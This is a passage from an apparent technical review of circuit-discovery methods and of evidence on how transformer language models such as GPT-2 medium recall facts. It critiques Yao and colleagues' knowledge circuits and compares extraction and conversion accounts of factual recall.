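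EAP-IG does not in itself require thousands of edges. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues used 300, while Ou and colleagues kept 8,000. The two studies also selected edges differently, which matters because a top-n list can contain many edges that lead nowhere.

The facts differ too. Ou and colleagues trained the models further on short biographies and drew each person's city, field of study and employer at random. For each type of knowledge, they used 300 prompts to search for a circuit. "France" resembles "French", but an invented name is unrelated to the person's employer, so the model may need more connections to recall such facts. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

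The replacement values probably do not explain the gap. In their experiment, Chen, Jin and colleagues found much larger circuits with zeros than with values from other prompts, yet Yao and colleagues used zeros and found the smaller circuits.

Researchers would have to run both methods on the same facts with the same replacements, and plot faithfulness against the number of edges, to separate these causes. Without that comparison, they can't tell from the two sizes how much of GPT-2 medium a fact needs.

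### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the size of the model and on what the circuit is for.

- **Up to a few hundred million parameters, with few relations:** use EAP-IG to remove the edges with negligible scores, then run ACDC on the rest. This saves most of the time and still tests substitutes in sequence.
- **About one to ten billion parameters:** use EAP-IG with five steps and select the edges greedily. Each original prompt needs a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, because the method blends their embeddings position by position.
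- **Many prompts with varied wording:** use Edge Pruning if enough processors are available, and test the circuit on prompts that played no part in training the masks.
- **Finding the important MLPs in a large model before looking at edges:** use relevance patching, then check the top few by direct patching.
- **Finding the weights inside an MLP:** DiscoGP is the obvious candidate, although its published results for facts are only for GPT-2 small.

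## Running the retained subgraph on its own

Pruning leaves a list of edges. To find out whether these are enough to recall a fact, researchers run the model with only those edges intact, on facts that played no part in the search:

1. They set the switch i in the edge-cutting formula to 1 for every edge in the circuit and to 0 for every other edge.
2. They give the model a test prompt. Each node adds up what arrives through its remaining edges, plus the replacement values for the cut ones, and calculates its output from that sum.
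3. They compare the final probabilities with those of the full model on the same prompt.

All the cuts take effect at once. In the circuit that Yao and colleagues found for "French", the MLP in layer 17 has incoming edges from only three heads, whereas it receives about 300 terms in the full model. If the removed terms are replaced with zeros, the MLP receives only the sum of the three heads' outputs. Those outputs also differ from normal, because the heads have lost most of their own inputs.

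If the subgraph scored well on the validation facts, that would be partly because the search kept the edges that helped with them.

### Standalone performance and faithfulness

A circuit's standalone performance is how well it answers when every edge outside it is ablated. Its faithfulness is how closely its behavior matches the full model's. If the full model recalls the languages of 2 out of 12 countries and the circuit recalls those of 9, the circuit performs well on its own but is not faithful.

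For a continuous score such as the logit difference, researchers can use the normalised measure of Hanna and colleagues, (m − b′) / (b − b′). Suppose that the full model scores 4 on the original prompts (b) and −1 on the corrupted ones (b′), and that the circuit scores 3 (m). Then

faithfulness = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4 / 5 = 0.8

A value of 1 means the circuit and the full model have the same average score, and a value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompts. Some studies instead divide the circuit's score by the model's, which gives 75% in this example. On that measure, a circuit with no edges would score −25% instead of 0.

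Neither version shows whether the circuit and the model agree on individual facts. If the model scores 4 on both France and Japan, and the circuit scores 6 on France and 2 on Japan, faithfulness is still 1.

### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

The standalone test is a test of sufficiency, because it shows whether the circuit can produce the answer without the rest of the model. To test necessity, researchers remove the circuit from the full model and see whether the answer disappears. Miller and colleagues distinguish four versions of these experiments:

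| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The model still answers correctly | Sufficiency |
| Original | Ablate the circuit | The model no longer answers correctly | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's original values | The right answer returns | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The right answer does not return | Necessity |

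Ablating everything outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring a head's original output in a corrupted run. The restored output is available to every later component, including those the circuit does not connect to that head, so the original information can reach the model's output by a route outside the circuit. With everything else ablated, information from the original prompt can travel only along the circuit's own edges.

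A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. In the earlier example of two edges that could each carry "French" to the output, the search cut edge a and kept edge b. The circuit with b gives the right answer, but so does the full model without b, because a is still there. A circuit can also be necessary but not sufficient. If the model needs two edges together and the circuit contains only one, removing the circuit stops the model from giving the right answer, but the circuit cannot produce that answer alone.

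The pruning rule does not establish that the full model needs a retained connection, because the full model may have a substitute that the search has already deleted. Yao and colleagues ran their circuits alone, so their main results are about whether a circuit is sufficient to recall a fact.

They call this property "completeness", a word that other researchers use differently. Wang and colleagues, who described the indirect-object circuit, call a circuit complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* gives their formal version. For every set K of components in the circuit C, the incompleteness score

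|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where M is the full model and F measures performance. The circuit therefore has to resemble the model after damage as well as before it.

In the example with two edges, the log-probability of "French" is −0.205 in the circuit, which nearly matches −0.200 in the full model. If K contains edge b, the log-probability falls to −2.5 in the circuit but only to −0.205 in the model. The incompleteness score is 2.295 because the circuit lacks a substitute for b that the full model has.

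Researchers cannot try every K, because even a circuit of 92 edges has about 5 × 10²⁷ subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled sets at random, removed whole groups of heads with the same role, and searched greedily for the sets that gave the worst scores. Hanna and colleagues consider such tests demanding and see no obvious way to choose sensible sets, so they measured only faithfulness. They expect many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, but few can be both faithful and complete.

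### Results for 14 relations

Yao and colleagues ran circuits for 14 relations in GPT-2 medium. The table gives Hit@10, the share of facts for which the right answer is among the ten most probable tokens. The last column is calculated from their separate table of how many facts in the whole dataset GPT-2 medium gets right by the same measure.

| Relation | Edges | Validation, model | Validation, circuit | Test, model | Test, circuit | Whole dataset, model |
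|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and antonym | 573 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Word and first letter | 432 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Word and last letter | 230 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Object and category | 102 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Work and location | 422 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
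| Country and capital | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Landmark and country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Country and language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Person and native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Name and religion | 423 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Occupation and age | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Occupation and gender | 226 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
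| Name and birthplace | 276 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Average | – | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

On the validation facts, the average falls from 0.98 to 0.73, which is why Yao and colleagues say the circuits keep over 70% of the model's performance. The comparison is a little unfair to the circuits, because the researchers chose these facts for being ones the full model got right. A different system that was equally good overall would make some mistakes on facts chosen this way.

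The averages on the test facts, 0.44 and 0.47, are nearly equal, but they are a misleading measure of how closely the circuits follow the model. The circuit does better than the model on five relations, equally well on five and worse on four. The mean absolute difference is 0.24, so gains and losses mostly cancel out in the averages.

Some of the ties also fail to show that the circuit is faithful to the model. The circuit and the model both score zero on capitals and 0.10 on places of work. Even where the scores are higher, as with last letters, where both get 76% right, they may be right about different words.

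The circuit for fruit colours fails most clearly. It has 433 edges, more than most of the others, but the score falls from 0.93 to 0.13 when the circuit runs on its own. It reaches only 0.20 even on the facts used to find it, so the search removed connections that the model needs for this relation.

### Circuits that outperform the model

Yao and colleagues call the improvements on test facts one of their most fascinating observations. They suggest that noise from other components may hold the full model back, although their signed score favours such improvements anyway.

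Some improvements appear on held-out facts, so the search did more than memorise the validation set, but the deleted edges were not necessarily noise. Both "the" and "a" are reasonable continuations of "The official language of France is", so an edge that promotes either word has a sensible effect. Deleting many such edges could lift "French" into the top ten without making the model any better at distinguishing France from Spain.

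To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could rank the right language only against other languages. If the circuit ranks the right language first more often than the full model does, other components were probably interfering with recall. If the circuit improves only relative to words like "the", Yao and colleagues' interpretation has little support.

Several of the test sets are also very small. The language scores of 0.16 and 0.75 fit 2 and 9 right answers out of 12. For five relations, including landmarks, every score is a multiple of 0.04, which would fit 25 facts per set. The landmarks score would then have risen from 4 right answers to 9. Even if no other answers changed, five changes would all go in the same direction one time in 16 if each were equally likely to go either way. The gain for languages is harder to attribute to chance, since seven changes would all go in the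 same direction only one time in 64.

Yao and colleagues' code comes with an example command for capitals that uses 20 facts and a threshold of 0.01. The dataset has only 24 capitals, so if all 20 facts are used in the search, at most four remain for the test.

### Test scores that do not fit the fact counts

The test results have a more basic problem. According to the count for the whole dataset, GPT-2 medium gets all 24 capitals and all 24 languages right. The full model should therefore score 1.00 on any test set drawn from these facts, whether or not the researchers filtered it, but the reported scores are 0.00 and 0.16.

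The gap between accuracy on the whole dataset and on the test set also appears in larger relations. The model gets the first letter right for 236 of the 241 words in the whole dataset (98%), but for only 36% of those in the test set. For birthplaces, accuracy is 94% on the whole dataset and 7% on the test set. The averages over the 14 relations are 79% and 44%.

The test setup seems to have lowered the full model's scores. Yao and colleagues may have worded the prompts differently or looked for a different form of the answer, since GPT-2 has separate tokens for "French" with and without a leading space. They do not explain the difference.

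The choice of baseline matters because the evidence for noise depends on the full model doing badly. The circuits outperformed the full model on the test set for antonyms, landmarks, languages, native languages and birthplaces. Against the full model's results on the whole dataset, only the native-language circuit is still ahead, at 0.76 against 0.34. The circuit for countries and languages scores 0.75, which is above the full model's 0.16 on the test set but below its 1.00 on the whole dataset.

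This substitute comparison is rough, because the circuits did not run on the whole dataset. But the validation results are safer to use until someone repeats the test and finds out why the full model fails on facts it can apparently recall. They show that a few hundred edges can often reproduce much of the model's recall on the facts used to find them. They provide little evidence about whether circuits can outperform the full model, because the full model already scores at or near perfect.

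### The size of the circuits and the random control

Yao and colleagues say that the circuits make up less than 10% of the graph. That limit is correct but much too high, since even the largest circuit has only 0.7% of the edges in the smaller version of the graph and 0.25% of those in the larger one.

The true shares may be smaller still. Miller and colleagues note that the ACDC software counts some edges that their own software leaves out, called "direct computation" and "placeholder" edges. These only connect parts of a single component, such as a head's query input and its query. Yao and colleagues built on the ACDC code, so their circuit sizes may include such edges. A few thousand extra edges hardly change the size of the whole graph, but removing them could noticeably shrink a circuit of 92 edges.

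To check whether any small circuit would do as well, Yao and colleagues made random connected circuits of the same sizes. All of them scored 0.00 on the test facts. This rules out the possibility that recall survives almost any pruning, but outperforming random circuits is an easy test to pass.

One reason is that some edges seem to be necessary for nearly everything a model does. The edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which mattered so much for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, is likely one of them. If GPT-2 medium has a similar edge, a random set of 329 edges from its full graph would include it about one time in 700. Random circuits can therefore fail because they lack general-purpose edges, regardless of which edges they include for countries and languages.

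*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to circuits from earlier studies. The circuits were far from random subnetworks but fell short of the ideal, so a circuit can be much better than a random one without describing the model well.

Researchers could use harder controls. They could start each random circuit with the edges shared by the circuits for most relations, and choose only the rest at random. They could also compare the circuit with one of the same size for another relation, although this mainly tests whether the circuit is specific to its facts.

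A third control would repeat the search with shuffled answers, so that France is paired with Japanese and Japan with Spanish. This search would not select for connections that recall true facts. If the resulting circuit still ranks the correct languages of held-out countries in the top ten, a high Hit@10 score requires little more than promoting languages in general.

The simplest control is to guess the same answers for every test fact without using a circuit. For languages, these could be the ten most common ones among the validation facts. For gender, where the answer is "man" or "woman", a fixed list would always include the right answer, so the circuit's score of 0.66 is worse than fixed guessing. The random circuits' score of 0.00 on gender shows only that they don't produce either word.

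Running time is no longer a good reason to leave these controls out. Each extra search used to take a day or two, but the code that Yao and colleagues published now also includes EAP-IG, which takes three to four minutes on one graphics processor for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

### How the settings of the test change the result

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices. The last column gives the settings in the tests of Yao and colleagues.

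| Choice | Options | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the graph | Heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, or sparse features | Heads and MLPs |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zeros, an average, a value from another prompt, or noise | Zeros |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | All |
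| Direction | Ablate the original run, or restore original values in a corrupted run | Ablate |
| Which part | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Researchers compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then kept finished circuits fixed and changed only the test.

Wang and colleagues reported that the indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when they ablated nodes at particular token positions, replacing their activations with averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated edges instead of nodes, and lower scores when they ablated every token position. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages also lowered the scores, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Depending on how these choices were combined, the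 same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%.

Cutting edges at the specified positions gave one of the highest scores, with a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This is awkward for the original explanation, because this test best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed, a circuit of particular edges at particular tokens.

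Smaller details also affected the score. It rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to calculate the average for the cut connections, and it was higher for sentences that began with the repeated name than for those that began with the other name.

The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing by the model's logit difference. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05 = 98% recovery. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. This gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model has almost no preference. In the real data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

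Those outliers come partly from dividing by small numbers, but the circuit was also inconsistent on ordinary prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not for many individual sentences.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's, measured by KL divergence. It tested the circuits for indirect objects, year completion and Python documentation. The circuits for indirect objects and documentation failed to behave like the full model even on some normal inputs from their own tasks.

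### A circuit for recalling sports

Earlier researchers found the case closest to a knowledge circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B. The prompt gives Tiger Woods playing golf as an example, then asks which sport another athlete, such as Phil Simms, plays. The answer is football, baseball or basketball, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside this circuit, first with averages over many players and then with values from a prompt about a player of a different sport. The share of right answers was much lower with the other player's values, at zero.

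A circuit that fails completely may still contain information about the player, because the replacement values can make the test much harder. If the replacement values for a prompt about Phil Simms come from a prompt about Babe Ruth, the cut edges carry evidence for baseball, and the circuit has to supply enough evidence for football to outweigh it. Values averaged over players of all three sports favour none of the sports strongly. Ablating the whole model shows the same contrast, with accuracy of about 33% using averages and 0% using the other player's values.

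The result does not refute the earlier work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not every connection it needs. But it shows that a statement like "the circuit recalls the fact" leaves out a lot, because the same edges can seem useful or useless depending on what the rest of the model is doing.

Yao and colleagues set the other edges to zero, so their circuits have not been tested against values that favour another country's language. A circuit that produces "French" when the other edges carry zeros might produce "Japanese" when they carry values from a prompt about Japan. But circuits that fail with zeros, such as the one for the colours of fruit, might do better with averages, which would preserve the information that the answer is a colour.

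### A checklist for reported circuits

These questions help to judge a circuit that a study presents as sufficient for recalling a fact:

- Can the full model recall the test facts? If it scores near zero, the test cannot show whether the circuit is faithful.
- Did the researchers cut the same kind of thing that the circuit consists of? Miller and colleagues recommend cutting edges for a circuit of edges, and testing at particular tokens if the circuit specifies them.
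- Which replacement values did they use in the search and in the test? A result that holds with both averages and values from other prompts is more convincing than one that holds only with zeros.
- How many facts did they hold out, and how many different answers do those facts have? A score should be well above what a fixed list of common answers would achieve.
- On how many facts do the circuit and the model give the same answer? The study should report this along with the spread and the worst cases, because averages can hide large errors in both directions.
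- Does the model lose the fact when the circuit is removed? If not, the circuit is at most one of several ways to recall it.
- What did the circuit have to beat? Random edges are a minimum, and a search on shuffled answers is a better comparison.
- How did the researchers count the edges? A percentage means little without the total and without knowing whether it includes links inside components.

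## Reading what each part of the circuit does

If a circuit still produces "French" when it runs alone, its edges are enough for that answer, but this test doesn't show what each head contributes. To find that out, researchers check where each head attends, translate its output into words, and sometimes remove it to see how the answer changes. Only removal alters the computation, so the other two methods can suggest a head's role but not confirm it.

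### Turning a vector into words

The model itself converts a vector into word scores only once, after the last layer. Yao and colleagues apply the same conversion to the output n of each node in a circuit:

scores = W_U · LN(n)

Here LN is layer normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. If a head's top tokens are "language" and "Language", they infer that the head promotes words about language. This technique is called the logit lens. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) credits it to the blogger nostalgebraist, who described it in 2020. The paper applies it to the whole residual stream after each layer to get the model's provisional answer at that point.

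Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, so multiplying a head's output by 100 would leave the translation unchanged. The lens therefore shows which tokens a head favours, but not how much the head affects the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses direct logit attribution, a variant that keeps the size. It measures how much each head adds to the logit of a given token, and the paper splits that amount among the tokens the head attends to.

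The lens is least reliable in early layers. Training fits the unembedding matrix to the stream after the last layer, and early components may write information in a form that later layers still have to convert. The lens then returns irrelevant tokens or misses information that is present. In one of Merullo and colleagues' examples from GPT-2 medium, the lens decodes the first 12 of the 24 layers as nonsense. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which matters for their circuits because the nodes are most common in the lower layers. One remedy is to train a separate unembedding matrix for each head, but this takes a lot of compute.

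Decoding can also mislead in later layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how GPT-2 small recalls capital cities. The capital first overtakes the country in the residual stream at the MLP in layer 10, but decoding that MLP's output alone gives both words a probability of about zero.

When two words have close logits, a small addition can change which one leads. Suppose the stream gives "France" a logit of 12.0 and "Paris" 11.8, and the MLP adds 0.5 and 0.9. "Paris" now leads by 12.7 to 12.5. Suppose the MLP also adds 8 to an unrelated token that was far behind. When the MLP's output is decoded alone, that token takes nearly all the probability, and "Paris" gets less than 0.1%. A word's absence from a component's top tokens is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't help the model predict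 it.

The lens also misses indirect effects. A head that only changes where a later head attends need not promote any relevant word.

### The circuit for "French"

Yao and colleagues' main example is the circuit for "The official language of France is" in GPT-2 medium. They number layers and heads from 0, so L14H7 is head 7 in layer 14, and MLP17 is the MLP in layer 17.

| Component | Type | What Yao and colleagues report |
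|---|---|---|
| L7H14 | Relation head | Promotes names of languages, such as "Arabic", and feeds L14H7 |
| L14H13 | Relation head | Promotes "language" and "Language", and feeds MLP17 |
| L14H7 | Mover head | Has "French" in its output, and feeds both MLP17 and the final output |
| L15H0 | Not classified | Feeds MLP17 |
| MLP17 | MLP | "French" ranks first in the stream after it |
| L18H14 | Relation head | Helps to strengthen the answer |
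| L20H6 | Mover head | Helps to strengthen the answer |

A mover head attends from the last token to the subject and brings information from the subject to the last token. A relation head attends to the relation words and promotes tokens of the type the relation requires. A mixed head does both, though in Yao and colleagues' experiments the mixed heads usually behaved like mover heads.

Researchers apply these labels in different ways. Chughtai and colleagues classify a head by how much it adds to the logit of the right answer, not by its attention pattern. They call it a subject head if, averaged over many prompts with the same relation, the subject tokens account for more than ten times as much of that contribution as the relation words. It is a relation head if the ratio is more than ten the other way, and mixed otherwise. Attention patterns mostly agreed with this classification in the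 model they studied.

The label "mover" is more troublesome because its definition varies. Lv and colleagues use it for a head that carries the country's name to the last token. In Ou and colleagues' definition, a mover head also extracts facts about the subject. Whether such heads deliver "France" or "French" is one of the main disputes about factual recall, so the answer should not be inferred from the name alone.

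In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found that the last layer makes the right capital less likely. Many of its heads attend to the first token of the prompt and push the output toward common words such as "the" and "and". When they blocked this attention and subtracted a constant vector from the last MLP's output, the probability of the capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. Heads like these may be the "noise" that Yao and colleagues suspect worsens the full model's performance.

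### Removing a mover or relation head

Yao and colleagues also ablated the two types of head in the France example. Ablating the mover head made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, while ablating the relation head made filler words such as "a" and "that" more likely.

This ablation result is better evidence than attention patterns. It suggests that the mover head supplies what is specific to France, while the relation head indicates that the answer should be a language. However, the result comes from one prompt, and it does not show how the mover head helps. Removing the head should let other languages rise in the model's predictions whether the head delivers "French" directly or delivers "France" and a later MLP converts it.

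### Extraction by attention heads

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed that recall has three steps. First, early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Attention then carries the relation to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right fact from the vector at the subject's last token.

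Researchers tested about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-J and the largest GPT-2, using only facts that the model got right. To see when information reaches the end of the prompt, they stopped the last token from attending to certain words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45% and mattered most in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

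For the MLPs, the researchers decoded the vector at the last subject token and measured what share of its top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, this share was close to 50%. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the tokens included "NFL" and "quarterback". Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that token reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. This intervention directly changes the model's computation, but the researchers measured its effect through the logit lens. Zeroing ten MLPs may also have produced vectors that the later layers could not process normally.

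The evidence for extraction comes from decoded attention outputs. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2, the combined output of the heads in at least one layer had the model's answer as its top token. For MLPs, the figure was 31.3%. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before extraction, so the heads were not just copying the subject's most prominent token. Some heads also seem to store facts in their own weights. In about three in ten of these cases, a head's weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer independently of earlier layers.

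### Conversion by an MLP

Merullo and colleagues describe a different process, which resembles applying a function to an argument. They gave GPT-2 medium one solved example and asked for the capital of Poland. The top token in the stream was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19. They attribute the change to that layer's MLP.

They tested this by giving the model prompts that had nothing to do with capitals and replacing the MLP outputs in the last six layers with that MLP's output. One prompt repeated the phrase "table mug free China" and stopped before the next "China". After the replacement, the model favoured "Beijing". Across all countries, the right capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd, and it became the top token in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases, the replacement had no real effect.

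Lv and colleagues studied the earlier step in GPT-2 small, where two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, attend to the country and had the largest positive effects on the answer in patching experiments. The more these heads attended to the country, the more their output pointed towards its name (the correlations were 0.77 and 0.90). The MLP in layer 10 then moves the residual stream from the country towards the capital. To isolate this effect, the researchers approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector. Within the plane defined by the two words, the constant vector had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital, compared with 0.361 for the MLP's whole output.

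These roles are not fully separate, however, because L9H8 also converts countries into capitals by itself. When Lv and colleagues gave it only the embedding of a country's name, some of the top tokens were still capitals.

### Adding up weak contributions

Chughtai and colleagues think that no single step retrieves the fact. In Pythia-2.8B, they found several components that each favour the right answer along with many wrong ones, and the right answer wins because it is the one they have in common. The following made-up numbers show how this could work for France:

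| Added to the logit of | French | Spanish | Paris | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If these were the only four tokens, either head alone would give "French" a probability of 44%, tied with a wrong answer, and both heads together would give it 78%.

In the real model, some subject heads promote the same fact whatever the prompt asks. One still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many countries or many sports. They seem not to depend on the subject, because patching the most important of them did not reduce performance on average. At the last token, the MLPs also promote all answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one. Chughtai and colleagues measured only the MLPs' direct effect at that token, so their results are compatible with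 Geva and colleagues' proposal that early MLPs enrich the subject.

The account also fits Merullo and colleagues' experiment. They inserted the same vector whether the country was China or Armenia, so it cannot have contained the name of the right capital. Suppose that "China" has a logit of 10, "Beijing" 7 and "Paris" 3, and that the vector adds 5 to every capital. "Beijing" then has the highest logit, 12, even though the vector raised "Paris" by the same amount. In the experiment, the correct capitals ranked about 10th before the vector was inserted, so the mention of the country had already made them fairly likely. Lv and colleagues' constant is also the same for every country. An MLP that seems to apply a function could therefore be raising a whole class of answers, after attention has done most of the selection among them.

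### Where the case for extraction falls short

Yao and colleagues favor the extraction account. The output of L14H7 already contains "French", and one of the head's edges leads directly to the final output. They also found that the probability of "France" at the last token stays near zero in every layer, whereas the conversion account seems to require the country to appear there before its language. They suspect that the conversion account holds only for a few relations, such as capitals.

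Merullo and colleagues had already reported that exception. They tested countries and languages in the same model, GPT-2 medium, and found that the country's name barely rose in the middle layers. They concluded that the process applies to one-to-one relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. The relation between countries and languages is not one-to-one, because many countries share a language. The France example therefore agrees with their results.

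Finding "French" in a head's output does not rule out a later conversion either. L9H8 in GPT-2 small carries both the country's name and some capitals, and L14H7 could do something similar. The near-zero probability of "France" also comes from the logit lens, which has the weakness that Lv and colleagues demonstrated.

Cutting L14H7's two outgoing edges separately would be more informative. If the head extracts "French", cutting its edge to MLP17 should leave most of its effect intact. If MLP17 does the conversion, that edge should matter most. Pruning kept both edges, so removing each one had an effect above the threshold when it was tested, but Yao and colleagues do not compare the sizes of the two effects. Decoding L14H7's output on "The capital city of France is" would also help. If the head still promotes "French", it resembles the subject heads of Chughtai and colleagues, and other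 components must match the fact to the question.

In the made-up table, removing the relation head helps "Paris" far more than "the", but Yao and colleagues mention only filler words. L14H7 may therefore promote "French" more selectively than a general subject head would.

The table below separates what researchers tested by intervening from what they inferred by reading outputs or attention.

| Claim | Intervention | Reading |
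|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on attention from the last token to the subject | Geva and colleagues blocked that attention | – |
| Early MLPs collect facts about the subject | Geva and colleagues set the MLPs to zero | They judged the effect from decoded tokens |
| Upper heads extract the answer | Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject | Extraction means that the answer is the top decoded token |
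| An MLP converts a country into its capital | Merullo and colleagues inserted its output into other prompts | The top token changes from country to capital |
| Relation heads do not depend on the subject | Chughtai and colleagues patched the heads | Their outputs vary little between subjects |
| The mover head supplies what is specific to France | Yao and colleagues ablated it | It attends to "France" and has "French" in its output |
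| L7H14 signals L14H7 to become active | None beyond pruning | L7H14 promotes names of languages |

The claim about L7H14 has the least support, and Yao and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could change what L7H14 sends to the query or key of L14H7 and see whether L14H7 still attends to "France".

### Heads that serve several relations

Attention head L7H14 appears in the circuits for official languages and official currencies. L21H12 appears in the circuits for countries and languages, cities and their countries, and names and birthplaces. Yao and colleagues think that L21H12 stores and maps information about countries, and suggest that such heads are tied to a topic rather than a single task.

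Other models have similar heads. Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head in Pythia-2.8B that is important for both sports and countries. In the largest GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and answers in the attention weights of 150 heads, and the most frequently used heads each held hundreds of these links. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found that L10H0 was active on many tasks, including some that need no stored knowledge, while L9H8 responded mainly to prompts about countries and was inactive on prompts about which company developed a product.

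A head shared by several circuits may do different things in each, because its effect depends on where it attends and which later components use its output. But if L21H12 helps with birthplaces as well as languages, finding it in the circuit for "French" is little evidence of where that particular fact is stored.

### Gradual and sudden answers

Yao and colleagues also tracked the average rank of the right answer from layer to layer. The rank improves gradually in GPT-2 medium and large, but sharply within a few layers in TinyLLaMA, which has fewer specialised heads in its later layers. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models' capacity for knowledge may explain the difference, but leave the question open.

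Averaging over many facts can make sudden changes look gradual. If the answer to one fact jumps to the top at layer 10, another at layer 14 and a third at layer 18, the average rank improves in small steps even though each answer's rank changes abruptly. Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT-2 medium recalls capitals and describe an abrupt switch from the country to its capital.

The lens may also contribute to the contrast between the models. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce its output, while TinyLLaMA uses two. Early vectors in GPT-2 may therefore be easier to decode, which would make the answer seem to emerge sooner. Plotting individual facts and decoding each layer with a matrix trained for that layer would show how much of the contrast remains.

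### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. Chughtai and colleagues found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, which would make adding up separate contributions less accurate.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for information about the relation in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with one to eight billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to identify which of five relations was involved, using the model's internal vectors just before it names the object and five training examples per relation. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

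| Input to the classifier | Llama 3, 1B | Llama 3, 3B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head's output separately | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Full state at the attention layers | 83.7% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| Each head's output, subject's last token only | 65.0% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |

Individual heads in these models carry information about the relation, and much of it comes from words other than the subject. This fits the idea of relation heads. But a classifier can use information that the model does not use, and Popovič and Färber warn that their method explains the classifier's decisions, not the model's computation.

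*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses interventions to study facts that change over time, so its prompts give a date as well as a subject and a relation. In all four models tested, changing the relation altered which heads attend to the subject, and at every layer it did so more than changing the date. The heads most sensitive to the relation were also causally important for the right answer. This makes Yao and colleagues' guess about L7H14 more plausible, since the relation does seem to affect which heads collect information from the subject.

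The same study found that, for dated facts, MLPs in the upper layers also help to choose among answers of the right kind, using the date to promote the one that was correct in that year. In Pythia-2.8B, the MLPs had promoted all such answers about equally.

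## Whether a fact has one circuit of its own

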